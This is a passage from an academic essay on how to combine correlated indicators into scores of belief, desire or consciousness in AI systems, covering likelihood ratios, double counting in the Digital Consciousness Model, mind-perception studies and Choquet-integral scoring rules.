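Correlation between features makes no difference to a realization score. A tile is square if it has four equal sides and four right angles. If a factory's tiles always have both features or neither, the features are perfectly correlated there, but a tile still needs both to be square and should get credit for each. Likewise, nearly every animal that perceives what is in front of it also believes what it perceives, but L1 and L2 are separate parts of the definition. If engineers built thousands of machines that satisfied L1 but not L2, the correlation would weaken, but a dog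 would fit the six platitudes as well as before.

An evidential score has to take other systems into account. Naming a goal is evidence of desire only if systems with desires do it more often than systems without them. If nearly every system that takes steps towards a goal can also name it, whether or not it has desires, an observer who has seen a system take those steps learns little more about whether it has desires from hearing it name the goal.

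### Dependence given the hypothesis

Let H be the hypothesis that a system has desires, and let I be the first indicator. The standard rule for updating on I, which Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, applies to tests for consciousness, is

Pr(H | I) / Pr(¬H | I) = [Pr(H) / Pr(¬H)] × [Pr(I | H) / Pr(I | ¬H)].

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. If 60 per cent of systems with desires show the sign and 20 per cent of systems without desires do, the ratio is 3, so seeing the sign triples the odds of H.

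When a second indicator J comes in, the observer should multiply the odds by

Pr(J | I, H) / Pr(J | I, ¬H),

which is the likelihood ratio of J for someone who already knows I. Multiplying by J's ordinary ratio gives the right answer only if the two ratios are equal. People usually secure this by assuming that the indicators are *conditionally independent*. Among systems with desires, showing one sign makes a system neither more nor less likely to show the other, and the same is true among systems without desires.

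Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, use an example from Wittgenstein to show what happens when the assumption fails. A man doubts a story in his newspaper, so he buys a second copy of the same paper to check. The second copy will contain the story whether or not it is true, so both probabilities in the fraction are 1, the ratio is 1, and he has learned nothing. If he had bought a different newspaper that relied on the same agency report, he would have learned a little, since the first paper might have garbled the report, but less than from a reporter who went to see for herself.

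Two signs of desire can be correlated across all systems and still provide separate evidence. Suppose half of all systems have desires, and two conditionally independent signs each appear in 60 per cent of those systems and 20 per cent of the others. Each sign then appears in 40 per cent of systems overall. If the signs were unrelated, they would appear together in 16 per cent of systems, but they appear together in 20 per cent. They are correlated because both are signs of desire, so an observer who dropped one because of the correlation would lose good evidence. To check for double counting, the observer should ask whether the signs are still correlated among systems that have desires, or among those that lack them.

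Finding two signs together is weaker evidence of desires than their separate ratios suggest if the signs tend to occur together in systems without desires, and stronger evidence if they tend to occur together in systems with desires. With an exact copy both effects occur, but the weakening is larger. On the figures above, a sign and its copy appear together in 20 per cent of systems without desires, five times the 4 per cent expected if the two were independent. They appear together in 60 per cent of systems with desires, only about 1.7 times the expected 36 per cent. The combined ratio is therefore 3, the same as for the original sign alone, rather than 9.

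### Five signs or one

Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 1/6 that a system has some property, which is odds of 1 to 5. The system then shows five signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the signs are conditionally independent, the odds become

(1/5) × 3⁵ = 243/5 = 48.6,

and the probability is 48.6/49.6, or about 0.98. If the five signs are five copies of one, the observer should multiply by 3 only once. The odds are then 3/5 and the probability is 0.375. An observer who mistakes the second situation for the first will go from thinking the property less likely than not to being almost certain of it.

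The same mistake exaggerates evidence against a property. With the figures of 60 and 20 per cent, the absence of a sign has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.8, or a half. One absence lowers the probability from 1/6 to about 0.09. Five copies of that absence, treated as independent, lower it to 0.006. So a score that counts evidence twice may be too high or too low, and will often be too extreme.

Between these two cases lie indicators that overlap partly. For correlated measurements, statisticians use an *effective number* of items,

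n / [1 + (n − 1)r],

where n is the number of items and r is the correlation between each pair. Five items with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective number of 5/3, or about 1.7. However many items one adds at that correlation, the effective number never reaches 2, and even 40 of them come to only 1.95.

The formula concerns the variance of an average. If each item has variance σ² and each pair has correlation r, the variance of the average of n items is

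σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

The average of m independent items would have variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance of the correlated items' average and solving for m gives the effective number of items. This is the right correction for finding how precisely five similar thermometers measure a room's temperature.

The derivation does not justify using it for likelihood ratios as well, by multiplying the odds by 3 "1.7 times" to get a probability of about 0.56. We can consider two pairs of indicators. In each pair, both indicators have a likelihood ratio of 3, and their correlation is 0.5 both among systems with the property and among systems without it.

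| | Systems with the property | Systems without it | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common signs: how often each occurs | 90% | 30% | |
| Common signs: how often both occur | 85.5% | 19.5% | 4.4 |
| Rare signs: how often each occurs | 6% | 2% | |
| Rare signs: how often both occur | 3.18% | 1.02% | 3.1 |

Both pairs have an effective number of 1.33, but the common signs together are considerably better evidence than the rare ones. The correlation and the separate ratios therefore do not determine the combined ratio. Using the correlation across all systems would be even worse, because it would discount indicators for tracking the property.

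### How people's attributions correlate

Psychologists have collected a lot of data on which mental capacities go together. Most of it concerns the capacities people attribute to various beings, which may not be the capacities those beings have.

An influential study by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) found two dimensions in people's judgements: *experience*, which includes hunger, pain, fear and joy, and *agency*, which includes planning, memory and self-control. According to *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), the study found that people credit a robot with moderate agency and little experience, a dog with the reverse, and a typical human with plenty of both.

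Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) argued in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life* that it was premature to conclude that people think the mind has two parts, because the two dimensions might show how people tell beings apart rather than how they divide up mental life. Among 40 capacities, they found three groups, which they called body, heart and mind. The HRI Scale Database's list of their items, *Rethinking People's Conception of Mental Life* (2025), puts "having desires" and "having intentions" under body, along with hunger, pain and fatigue.

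Other researchers count the dimensions differently. Malle proposed three, concerning feelings, social and moral capacities, and dealing with the outside world. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* reports two groups of attributions to robots, one of specific skills such as recognising objects and making plans, and one of broader capabilities and experiences. *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* reports four studies in which a single dimension was enough. That dimension ran from things with no mind, such as rocks and chairs, to adult humans.

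Part of this disagreement may come from what the researchers correlated. If a study includes both a chair and an adult human, almost any two capacities will be correlated across the things in it, because people think the chair has neither and the human has both. This kind of correlation does not weaken the evidence, and it might disappear in a study of only humans or only furniture. The single dimension still appeared when the list of beings and capacities changed, so people seem to have a general notion of having more or less of a mind, but that does not show that planning and hunger are evidence of the same thing.

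People mostly attribute more agency than experience to AI systems. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes a study in which people rated ChatGPT this way, and gave it higher ratings for both after seeing three short prompts with its replies.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to rate, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 capacities. Using factor analysis, which identifies items whose ratings rise and fall together, they found three groups. The average rating was 4.60 for cognitive capacities, 1.75 for emotional ones and 1.12 for physiological ones. The cognitive group included "knowing things" and "remembering things", while the emotional group included "holding beliefs" and "having intentions", along with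 free will and self-awareness.

That is awkward for a functionalist who hopes to derive the definition of belief from people's attributions. On most accounts, anyone who knows something also believes it, and L2 and L5 describe states that sound more like knowing than like feeling. People may have taken "holding beliefs" to mean having convictions, such as religious or political ones. If so, the grouping reflects the wording of the question more than their views about the role of belief.

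The experiment also showed that ratings can be correlated for reasons outside the systems being rated. Before answering, some participants watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as companions. They rated cognitive capacities at 5.00 on average, compared with 4.47 for everyone else, and emotional capacities at 2.15, compared with 1.62. Ratings for physiological capacities hardly differed. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned. The video raised many ratings at once without changing anything about the models. So if one person says that a model reasons, knows things and has intentions, an observer should not count these as three independent reports, because a single impression may have produced all three.

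*Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, which reports research on the capacities people attribute to babies and young children, uses such correlations as evidence about the concepts of the people who answer. This use is sensible, and the correlations may even help to show which claims about the mind are platitudes. But to combine evidence about a system, an observer needs to know how its features are related in systems that have the property in question and in systems that lack it, and people's ratings do not provide that information.

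### The Digital Consciousness Model

The largest attempt so far to combine such indicators for AI is the Digital Consciousness Model, which Shiller and colleagues developed, mainly at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The model assesses consciousness, in the sense of there being something it is like to be the system, rather than belief or desire. But it has to deal with correlated evidence on a large scale, and Shiller and colleagues discuss this problem openly.

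The model has three main layers. The bottom layer has 206 *indicators*, such as being made of carbon-based molecules, having internal representations of oneself, or solving the visual puzzles in the ARC test. Indicators are evidence for 20 *features*, such as biological similarity, self-modelling and intelligence, often through 70 more specific subfeatures. The top layer has 13 *stances*, which are views about what indicates consciousness. Some are scientific theories. Under global workspace theory, for example, the relevant sign is a central store that makes selected information available to the rest of the system. Others are informal, such as the view that a system is probably conscious if dealing with it feels like dealing with a person.

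In each stance, two numbers specify how strongly each feature supports consciousness. *Support* is how many times more common the feature is in conscious systems than in others, and *demandingness* is how rare it is in systems that are not conscious. "Moderate" support is initially a ratio of 3, but the model adjusts the numbers when it combines them. A feature with moderate support and moderate demandingness has a final likelihood ratio of about 2.4 when present and 0.55 when absent.

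The evidence about 2024 language models came from sixteen experts, who estimated how likely the models were to have each indicator, though ten of them answered only in part. Two experts answered for chickens. The researchers supplied the answers themselves for humans and for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used fixed scripts to imitate a psychotherapist. The model starts with a probability of 1/6 for every system and calculates a result for each stance. It then averages these results, giving more weight to the stances that a separate group of 13 experts found more plausible.

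| System | Median probability, averaged over stances | Results for single stances |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Chickens | 0.49 | 0.20 to 0.82 |
| 2024 language models | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.57 |
| ELIZA | 0.006 | 0.03 at most |

Overall, the evidence counted against consciousness in the 2024 models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, with a combined likelihood ratio of 0.43. It counted in favour of consciousness on four stances, most strongly on the one focused on complex cognition. The results do not cover later reasoning models and agents.

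In their project summary, *Digital Consciousness Model Results and Key Takeaways*, arvomm, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2026) do not endorse the model's probabilities, which depend heavily on the prior of 1/6. They put more trust in the comparisons between systems. The full report supports this by showing that the order of the systems stays the same when the prior changes. This check is weaker than it may seem, because if two systems have the same prior odds, the one with the larger likelihood ratio ranks higher whatever those odds are. The ratios could still be wrong because the model counted some evidence twice, and changing the prior would not reveal that error.

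The model's output is an evidential score, but Shiller and colleagues suggest in a note that people who think consciousness is vague or comes in degrees might be able to read it as something like a realization score, which measures how determinately or to what degree a system is conscious. This seems wrong. The figure of 0.49 for chickens is partly due to disagreement among theories, some of which require an ability to represent one's own mental states. If researchers settled that disagreement, the figure would move towards 0 or 1 without any change in how conscious chickens are.

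### What the model assumes about independence

The model treats the indicators of a feature as independent once one knows whether the system has the feature. Shiller and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, because many indicators depend on a common ability, and say it risks counting evidence twice. They made it because it keeps the calculations manageable and because it is hard to specify how more than 200 indicators depend on one another. They think the model's layers partly protect against counting evidence twice, since overlapping indicators can affect the result only through the feature or subfeature they share.

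A small example shows how this works. Suppose a conscious system has feature F with probability 0.8, and a system that is not conscious has it with probability 0.2. Five signs are each three times as common in systems with F as in systems without it, and they have no other connection with consciousness. Given F, they are independent of one another. All five together are then 243 times as likely with F as without it. To find their likelihood ratio for consciousness, we have to average over whether the system has F:

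(0.8 × 243 + 0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 243 + 0.8 × 1) = 194.6/49.4 ≈ 3.9.

The probability of consciousness rises from a prior of 1/6 to about 0.44, compared with 0.98 if the same five signs had been direct and independent evidence of it. More signs would hardly raise it further, because even if the observer were certain that the system had F, the likelihood ratio would be only 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the probability would be 0.444.

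But this only limits the damage. Suppose the five signs are copies of one another. The observer should then count one sign, whose ratio is

(0.8 × 3 + 0.2) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8) = 2.6/1.4 ≈ 1.86,

and the probability should be about 0.27. The model would still say 0.44.

| | Likelihood ratio for consciousness | Probability, from 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent signs of consciousness | 243 | 0.98 |
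| Five copies of one sign of consciousness, counted once | 3 | 0.375 |
| Five independent signs of feature F | 3.9 | 0.44 |
| Five copies of one sign of F, counted once | 1.86 | 0.27 |

The protection is weaker when the copies belong to different features. Fluency in language, for instance, could make a system seem intelligent, self-aware and socially skilled. Suppose one such ability produces a sign under each of five features, all with the same numbers as F. If the model counts each feature separately, it multiplies by 1.86 five times, giving a ratio of about 22 and a probability of 0.82. But the observer has seen only one ability, and if that ability is no better evidence of consciousness than a single sign of F, the probability should again be 0.27.

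Shiller and colleagues concede that independence is implausible for features too, for the additional reason that some theories treat certain features as relevant only in combination, for example because a system must have both to be conscious. A functionalist about belief and desire has the same worry about L3, which requires the two to work together.

Stances can overlap as well. Two of the 13 are versions of recurrent processing theory, which links consciousness to feedback loops from later stages of processing to earlier ones. One version is about perception and the other about feedback loops in general. If every stance gets equal weight, the two versions together count twice as much as global workspace theory. Since the model averages stances instead of multiplying them, this affects the result much less than repeated indicators could. Weighting the stances by plausibility also gave nearly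 the same figures as weighting them equally.

### Drawing the indicators one by one

Another of the model's independence assumptions errs in the opposite direction. The experts give a probability for each indicator, but in each run of the model an indicator must be either present or absent, so the program draws its value at random. If experts give one indicator a probability of 0.8 and another 0.9, the first is present in 80 per cent of runs and the second in 90 per cent, and the two draws are independent.

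Shiller and colleagues point out that closely related indicators should usually be present or absent together. Since most of the indicators count in favour of consciousness, drawing them separately produces too many mixed runs and too few in which nearly all are present or nearly all are absent. This tends to understate the significance of what a system can or cannot do.

The two errors need not cancel. Suppose five indicators are copies of one sign, which appears in 60 per cent of conscious systems and 20 per cent of others, and experts think there is an even chance that a system shows it. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the features, so that each indicator bears directly on consciousness. Starting from 1/6 as before, and averaging over many runs, we get:

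| How the model treats the five copies | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Draws one answer and counts it once | 0.23 |
| Draws one answer for all five but counts it five times | 0.49 |
| Draws five separate answers and counts each one | 0.41 |

The first row is correct. Separate draws lower the exaggerated figure from 0.49 to 0.41, which offsets only about a third of the double counting. That proportion would change with different numbers, and intermediate features would make both errors smaller. Nobody has yet measured either error in the full model. Shiller and colleagues say that future versions could include correlations among the features and indicators, along with tests of how much those correlations matter.

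Experts' general views could also make their answers correlate. For example, one indicator is whether a system consistently prefers some activities to others. The report acknowledges that experts' answers for a language model may depend on what they think a preference is, which may in turn be connected with what they think of machine consciousness in general. A sceptic's outlook could then lower many answers at once, much as the companion video raised them. This would be hard to detect with only six complete surveys for language models.

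### Estimating dependence without known cases

Koch notes that combining indicators requires estimates of their conditional dependence, and that for AI there is nothing to estimate it from. To find out whether two signs still occur together among conscious AI systems, researchers would need one group of AI systems already known to be conscious and another known not to be, and nobody has either.

Animals and people provide better data, but the results may not carry over to AI. In humans, fluent speech about pain nearly always comes with a body that can be injured, while a language model has the speech without the body. Two signs that are closely connected in animals may be unconnected in machines, or vice versa. Koch argues that applying an indicator to AI therefore requires the additional assumption that it relates to consciousness in the same way in a different kind of system. Using human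 or animal data to judge how two indicators are related in AI requires a similar assumption.

These objections also apply to newer versions of the model. According to a note that Shiller and colleagues added to their report, *The Economist* used the same model and indicators in August 2026, with updated data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version. If Koch is right, that process cannot work by checking the results against AI systems whose consciousness is already established.

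*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) presents a later, related model that uses the earlier model's labels for strength of evidence. It replaces the stances with five levels of description: a system's behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, the living organism, and the organism in its environment. Each of the 37 indicators belongs to one level, and the indicators are independent given that level. The levels form a chain, and the default numbers linking each level to the next are 0.8 and 0.2, the same as for feature F above. Evidence therefore weakens as it passes from one level to another, but within a level the model multiplies the ratios directly.

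The seven indicators at the level of computation have the same names as the seven at the level of causal structure. They include information integration, a world model and a self-model. In the model's fly illustration, the same four indicators are present and the same three absent at both levels. For a language model, an indicator can be present at one level and absent at the other, because software may have an organisation that the hardware running it lacks. The second set can therefore add evidence about a language model, but it may add very little about a fly. The model includes no dependence between the two sets beyond the general link between levels.

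Chandaria and colleagues work out the result for language models on two invented sets of answers, to show how much it depends on how one reads the evidence. An optimist's answers give 0.397 and a sceptic's give 0.005. The sceptic grants only that language models can pass conversational tests for consciousness, and attributes this to skill at imitation. This is a claim about dependence among systems that are *not* conscious. A good enough imitator without consciousness would pass every version of the test, so passing a third version adds almost no evidence beyond passing two. The model cannot represent this claim, because it treats the versions as independent given the behavioural level. The sceptic's figure is low instead because all the other indicators are absent.

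### Why overlapping indicators are still useful

Researchers who keep only one indicator from each correlated group throw away information. In the example with feature F, the observer begins with a probability of 0.30 that the system has F. One sign raises it to 0.56, and five signs raise it to 0.99. If each sign can mislead for its own reasons, having several protects against error, just as a second newspaper lets a reader check whether the first misreported the agency. The five signs establish very little about consciousness beyond what F establishes, but they are a good way of finding out whether the system has F.

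Correlations also help researchers evaluate the indicators. Chandaria and colleagues contrast their method with a strategy that Bayne and others proposed in 2024. That strategy starts with beings that everyone agrees are conscious and moves step by step to less familiar ones, comparing several tests along the way. When tests that used to agree begin to disagree, researchers have a reason to trust at least one of them less. Koch suggests extending the strategy to organoids, which are small clusters of lab-grown tissue, and to other systems that lie between brains and ordinary computers. Disagreement among the tests would count against applying them to AI, while agreement would remove one objection without proving that the tests detect consciousness. The strategy requires tests that are similar enough for researchers to expect them to agree.

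Having two signs of desire in the planner is useful because they can disagree. As long as the planner names the gate and sends the trolley there, the second sign adds little to the first. If it named the gate while the trolley headed for the road, the observer would learn that what the planner reports is separate from what steers the trolley, which neither sign could show alone.

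## Rules for combining roles that need or repeat one another

Anyone who wants a single score for a mind has to combine the marks for its parts. The troubles with joint assignments, repeated platitudes, partner roles and correlated indicators suggest four conditions on a rule for doing this:

1. *Joint assignment*: every mark comes from the same choice of states for the mental terms.
2. *Restatement*: adding a platitude that only restates another leaves every system's score unchanged.
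3. *Partners*: what a system earns for filling a role depends on how well it fills the partner roles.
4. *Shared evidence*: if several indicators report one fact, the fact counts once.

The shared evidence condition applies to evidential scores, and the other conditions apply to realization scores. The partners condition only excludes rules under which desire makes no difference to the credit for belief. It leaves open how much credit belief should get without desire. Someone who thinks the recorder has no beliefs will give it none, while someone who thinks L3 is dispensable will give it quite a lot.

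People who combine many statistics about a country into one index face similar questions. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* advises them to consider whether correlations between indicators should affect the weights, and whether to let high scores on other indicators make up for a low score on one. As the example of the square tiles showed, correlations should not affect the weights in a realization score, though overlap in content should.

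### Four simple rules

The *weighted sum* is the additive score used so far. The *minimum* is the system's lowest mark. The *geometric mean* multiplies the n marks together and takes the nth root. *Core plus count* makes some platitudes compulsory, as Lewis's conjuncts are. A system that fails a compulsory platitude scores 0, and any other system scores the share of the remaining platitudes that it satisfies. Below, L3 is the only compulsory platitude.

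None of these rules satisfies or violates the joint-assignment condition by itself, because the condition concerns where the marks come from. Write F for the rule and fᵢ(a) for the mark on platitude i under assignment a. The condition requires

score = maxₐ F(f₁(a), ..., fₙ(a)),

and someone who checks each platitude separately calculates

F(maxₐ f₁(a), ..., maxₐ fₙ(a)).

Under all four rules, F never falls when a mark rises, so the separate score is never lower than the joint one. The cabinet with the log and the task file gets a perfect separate score on every rule. Its joint scores are 4/6 on the weighted sum with equal weights, 0 on both the minimum and the geometric mean, and 3/5 on core plus count.

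The rules differ on the other three conditions:

| Rule | Restatement | Partners | Shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Minimum | Satisfies | Satisfies, but too strictly | Satisfies for exact copies only |
| Geometric mean | Fails | Satisfies, but too strictly | Fails |
| Core plus count | Fails outside the core | Satisfies only through the core | Fails outside the core |

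The weighted sum fails the restatement condition because L7 and L8 raise the planner's score from 4/6 to 6/8, and it counts copied indicators in the same way. It also fails on partners, whatever the weights. Grabisch and Labreuche (2010), in *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals*, give an example with three options and two criteria, which we can treat as three systems scored on belief and desire. One system scores 0.4 on both, another scores 1 on belief and 0 on desire, and the third scores 0 on belief and 1 on desire. Suppose we think the balanced system is closest to having a mind. No weighted sum can rank it first, because the two weights add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more, and the system that scores 1 on that criterion gets at least 0.5, while the balanced system gets 0.4.

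Exact restatements do not affect the minimum, since repeating a mark does not change the lowest one. An instance such as L7 can still lower the score if the marks are graded. A system might act on its goals 80 per cent of the time in general but only 30 per cent when the goal is water. Adding L7 would then reduce its score from 0.8 to 0.3. The minimum also makes the credit for each role depend on every other role, whether or not they are partners. The planner scores 0, the same as a stone, because it has no senses, even though perception and desire are not partners on the list.

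The minimum has a further fault when it is applied to indicators. Suppose a system has desires, and an observer runs five checks for them, each of which wrongly gives a negative result 10 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all five checks are positive only 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the time, and the minimum is 0 in the other 41 per cent of cases. Repeating a test to guard against mistakes therefore makes a false negative more likely.

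When every mark is 0 or 1, the geometric mean gives the same results as the minimum. With graded marks it is less strict than the minimum. A system with 0.9 for belief and 0.1 for desire gets √0.09, or 0.3, compared with a minimum of 0.1 and an ordinary average of 0.5. But counting the belief mark twice raises the geometric mean to the cube root of 0.081, or about 0.43. The logarithm of a geometric mean is an ordinary average of logarithms, so repetition inflates it as it inflates a sum.

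Core plus count gives the recorder a score of 0 because it fails L3, which is compulsory. The planner scores 3/5. If we add L7 and L8 to the compulsory list, its score stays the same, but if we add them to the rest, it rises to 5/7. Outside the core, the rule only counts items and ignores their partners. A list of compulsory items also cannot require a system to have desires and pass at least one of two tests for belief, since making both tests compulsory is too strict and making neither compulsory is too lenient.

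### Sharing weight among similar platitudes

One way to keep the weighted sum is to choose weights so that repeating a role doesn't increase its total weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, developed a method for this with AI benchmarks in mind. A model that is good at one kind of task gets an unfair advantage if the benchmark includes many tasks of that kind.

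One method places the items in a space where distance represents dissimilarity and draws a ball of fixed radius around each one. It gives every point inside the balls equal weight and divides that weight equally among the items whose balls contain the point. An item's weight is its share of the total.

Suppose the space is a line and the radius is 1. If L1 is at 0 and L3 is at 10, each gets half the weight. Now add L8, a restatement of L3, also at 10. L3 and L8 share every vote, so each gets a quarter of the weight, and L1 keeps its half.

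Near-copies are harder, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer give up exact sharing among them. They require only that similar items get similar weights, and that a new near-copy hardly affects the weights of distant items. To see why, suppose three items are close together and a fourth is far away. A natural rule gives the distant item half the weight and lets the other three share the rest. If those three are equally spaced, each gets 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, it seems that the pair should share one portion, so the third gets 1/4 and each of the pair gets 1/8. But all three can be as close together as we like in both arrangements, so almost identical items would get quite different weights.

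The method needs a measure of distance, which the user must supply. This is a serious gap for platitudes, because distance is symmetric and implication is not. For example, L7 follows from L3 but not vice versa. If we put L7 at 11, near L3, then L3 and L7 get 0.3 each and L1 gets 0.4, so adding L7, a mere instance of L3, raises the total weight for acting on goals from 0.5 to 0.6. If we put L7 in the same place as L3 to prevent this, a machine that could only fetch water would get half the credit for acting on goals in general. It is better to remove instances from the list first, using something like Fine's account of parts, and then share weight only among tests that resemble each other without either implying the other. However we choose the weights, the result is still a weighted sum, so it cannot satisfy the partners condition.

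### Giving a value to every set

*Fuzzy measures and integrals in MCDA* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2004), a chapter on decisions with several criteria, gives an example that combines overlap and dependence. The director of a university chooses students for a management course by their marks, out of 20, in mathematics, statistics and languages. Students who are good at mathematics are usually good at statistics too, so for them the director would rather see some skill in languages. If two students both have 16 in mathematics, the director prefers one with 11 in statistics and 9 in languages to one with 13 and 7. But applicants need some scientific ability, so if both students have only 6 in mathematics, the director prefers the one with 13 in statistics and 7 in languages.

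No weighted sum can match these preferences, because the mathematics marks are equal within each pair and cancel out, leaving the same comparison both times. The geometric mean fails for the same reason. The director needs a rule that makes the value of statistics depend on which other subjects a student is good at.

The solution is to give weights to sets of items as well as to single items. A *capacity* μ assigns a number to every set, with 0 for the empty set, 1 for the full set, and never less for a larger set than for a smaller one inside it. Suppose we test a system in three ways. Mark b is for belief, and comes from checking in the morning whether the system's records match the yard. Mark c comes from repeating the check in the afternoon. Mark d is for desire, and comes from checking whether the system steers towards its stored goals. Here is one possible capacity:

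| Set | b | c | d | b, c | b, d | c, d | b, c, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

In an invented example, passing one belief test scores 0.2, and passing the second adds only 0.05. But passing one belief test and the desire test scores 0.9, three times the sum of their separate scores.

The capacity is enough if a system either passes or fails each test. For graded marks we need the *Choquet integral*, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1953. Arrange the marks from lowest to highest, a₍₁₎ ≤ a₍₂₎ ≤ ... ≤ a₍ₙ₎, and let a₍₀₎ be 0. Then

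score = Σ [a₍ᵢ₎ − a₍ᵢ₋₁₎] × μ(the items from the ith lowest upwards).

In effect, we raise a threshold from 0 to 1 and, at each level, look up the value of the set of items whose marks reach it. The score is the average of these values.

Consider system X, with marks of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for b, c and d, and system Y, with 0.6 for all three. For X, all three marks reach the bar until it passes 0.1. From there up to 0.9 only the belief marks reach it, and above 0.9 none do. So

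score of X = 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.30.

For Y, all three marks reach the bar up to 0.6, so Y scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.60.

| | b | c | d | Average | Choquet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| System Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

X has the higher average because the average counts belief twice and ignores X's lack of desires for those beliefs to work with. A weighted sum could also put Y ahead by giving desire a weight above 0.375. But it would then give more than 0.40 to a system that scores 0.1 on both belief tests and 0.9 on desire, which is too high for a system with almost no beliefs to guide its strong desires. The Choquet score for that system is 0.18.

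### Interaction indices

For larger capacities it is hard to see from the values which items overlap and which need each other. An *interaction index* summarises this for a pair of items. Murofushi and Soneda proposed it for pairs, and Grabisch extended it to sets of any size. The index compares what two items are worth together with what they are worth separately, and averages the comparison over the possible sets of other items. With three items, the index for b and c is

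I(b, c) = ½[μ(bc) − μ(b) − μ(c)] + ½[μ(bcd) − μ(bd) − μ(cd) + μ(d)].

The first bracket applies when the system has no desires, and equals 0.25 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.15. The second applies when it has them, and equals 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.7. The average is −0.425. A negative index means the items are substitutes, so having one reduces the value of adding the other. The effect here is much stronger when desire is present, because the first belief test then adds 0.8, from 0.1 to 0.9, which leaves only 0.1 for the second test to add.

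For belief and desire the calculation is

I(b, d) = ½[0.9 − 0.2 − 0.1] + ½[1 − 0.25 − 0.9 + 0.2] = ½(0.6) + ½(0.05) = 0.325.

A positive index means that the items are complements, or worth more together than separately. The index for belief test b and desire (d) is 0.325, and the index for c and d is the same. The figure for b and d averages two very different cases. They complement each other strongly if the system fails test c but hardly at all if it passes, because c then already supplies the belief that desire needs.

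Grabisch and Labreuche also recommend the *Shapley value* as a measure of each item's overall importance. It is the amount an item adds when we build up the full set one item at a time, averaged over all possible orders. Here it is about 0.24 for each belief test and 0.52 for desire, so the two belief tests together matter about as much as desire. Equal weights would give the belief tests two thirds of the total.

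*RIGA* (2023), a paper on finding good options when preferences are only partly known, gives another form of the Choquet integral, as a weighted sum of minimums. For this capacity it is

score = 0.2b + 0.2c + 0.1d − 0.15 min(b, c) + 0.6 min(b, d) + 0.6 min(c, d) − 0.55 min(b, c, d).

The terms with 0.6 are bonuses for having belief and desire together. Each belief test adds the bonus, so a system that passed both would get it twice, and the last term subtracts most of the duplicate.

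Several simpler rules are special cases of the Choquet integral. An additive capacity produces a weighted sum, and a capacity that assigns 1 to the full set and 0 to every other set produces the minimum. A compulsory platitude can work as what Grabisch and Labreuche call a *veto*, an item whose mark the score can never exceed. An item is a veto when every set without it has a value of 0.

Lewis's cluster also belongs to this family. Timonin (2016), in *Choquet integral in decision analysis*, explains that capacities with only the values 0 and 1 correspond to formulas built from minimums and maximums. Lewis joined conjunctions of most of the platitudes with "or". If we read "and" as a minimum, "or" as a maximum, and "most" as any four of the six, the cluster's score is the system's fourth-highest mark. This graded version of his definition is still sensitive to repetition, because "most" depends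 on how many platitudes are listed.

A capacity can satisfy the restatement condition exactly. If c is a copy of b, we give every set containing b the same value with or without c, and every set containing c the same value with or without b. The capacity also satisfies the partners condition if we set the values of pairs suitably. The joint-assignment condition still requires us to fix the states before looking up any values.

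### The cost of scoring by sets

A collection of n items has 2ⁿ subsets. The values of the empty set and the full set are fixed, so someone has to choose the other 2ⁿ − 2. Three items require 6 values, six platitudes require 62, and the 206 indicators of the Digital Consciousness Model would require about 10⁶².

The usual remedy is to allow interactions between pairs of items and none among larger groups. The number of free values is then

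n(n + 1)/2 − 1,

which is 5 for three items, 20 for six platitudes and 21,320 for 206 indicators. Grabisch and Labreuche think that pairs are generally enough in practice, and point out that people find it hard to understand interactions among three or more items.

But pairs are not enough when one item copies another and both need the same partner. To see why, write m for the coefficients in the formula with minimums, and suppose c is an exact copy of b. If b is present and d is absent, adding c must change nothing, so

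m(c) + m(bc) = 0.

If b and d are both present, adding c must again change nothing, so

m(c) + m(bc) + m(cd) + m(bcd) = 0.

It follows that m(bcd) = −m(cd). If we allow only pairwise interactions, m(bcd) is 0, so m(cd) must also be 0, and an exact copy rules out any bonus for combining belief with desire. In the running example c is not an exact copy, but the problem remains. If we keep the values for single items and for the two belief tests, and allow only pairwise interactions, the value of one belief test with desire must fall from 0.9 to 0.625. The second belief test would then be worth 0.375 to a system that had already passed the first.

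A better way to reduce the number of values we must choose is to merge the overlapping items first. We could replace b and c with a single belief mark, perhaps their average, and then give values to belief alone (0.25) and desire alone (0.1). With only these two values to choose, X still scores 0.30 and Y still scores 0.60. This works as long as we already know which items overlap and each item overlaps only with others in its own group.

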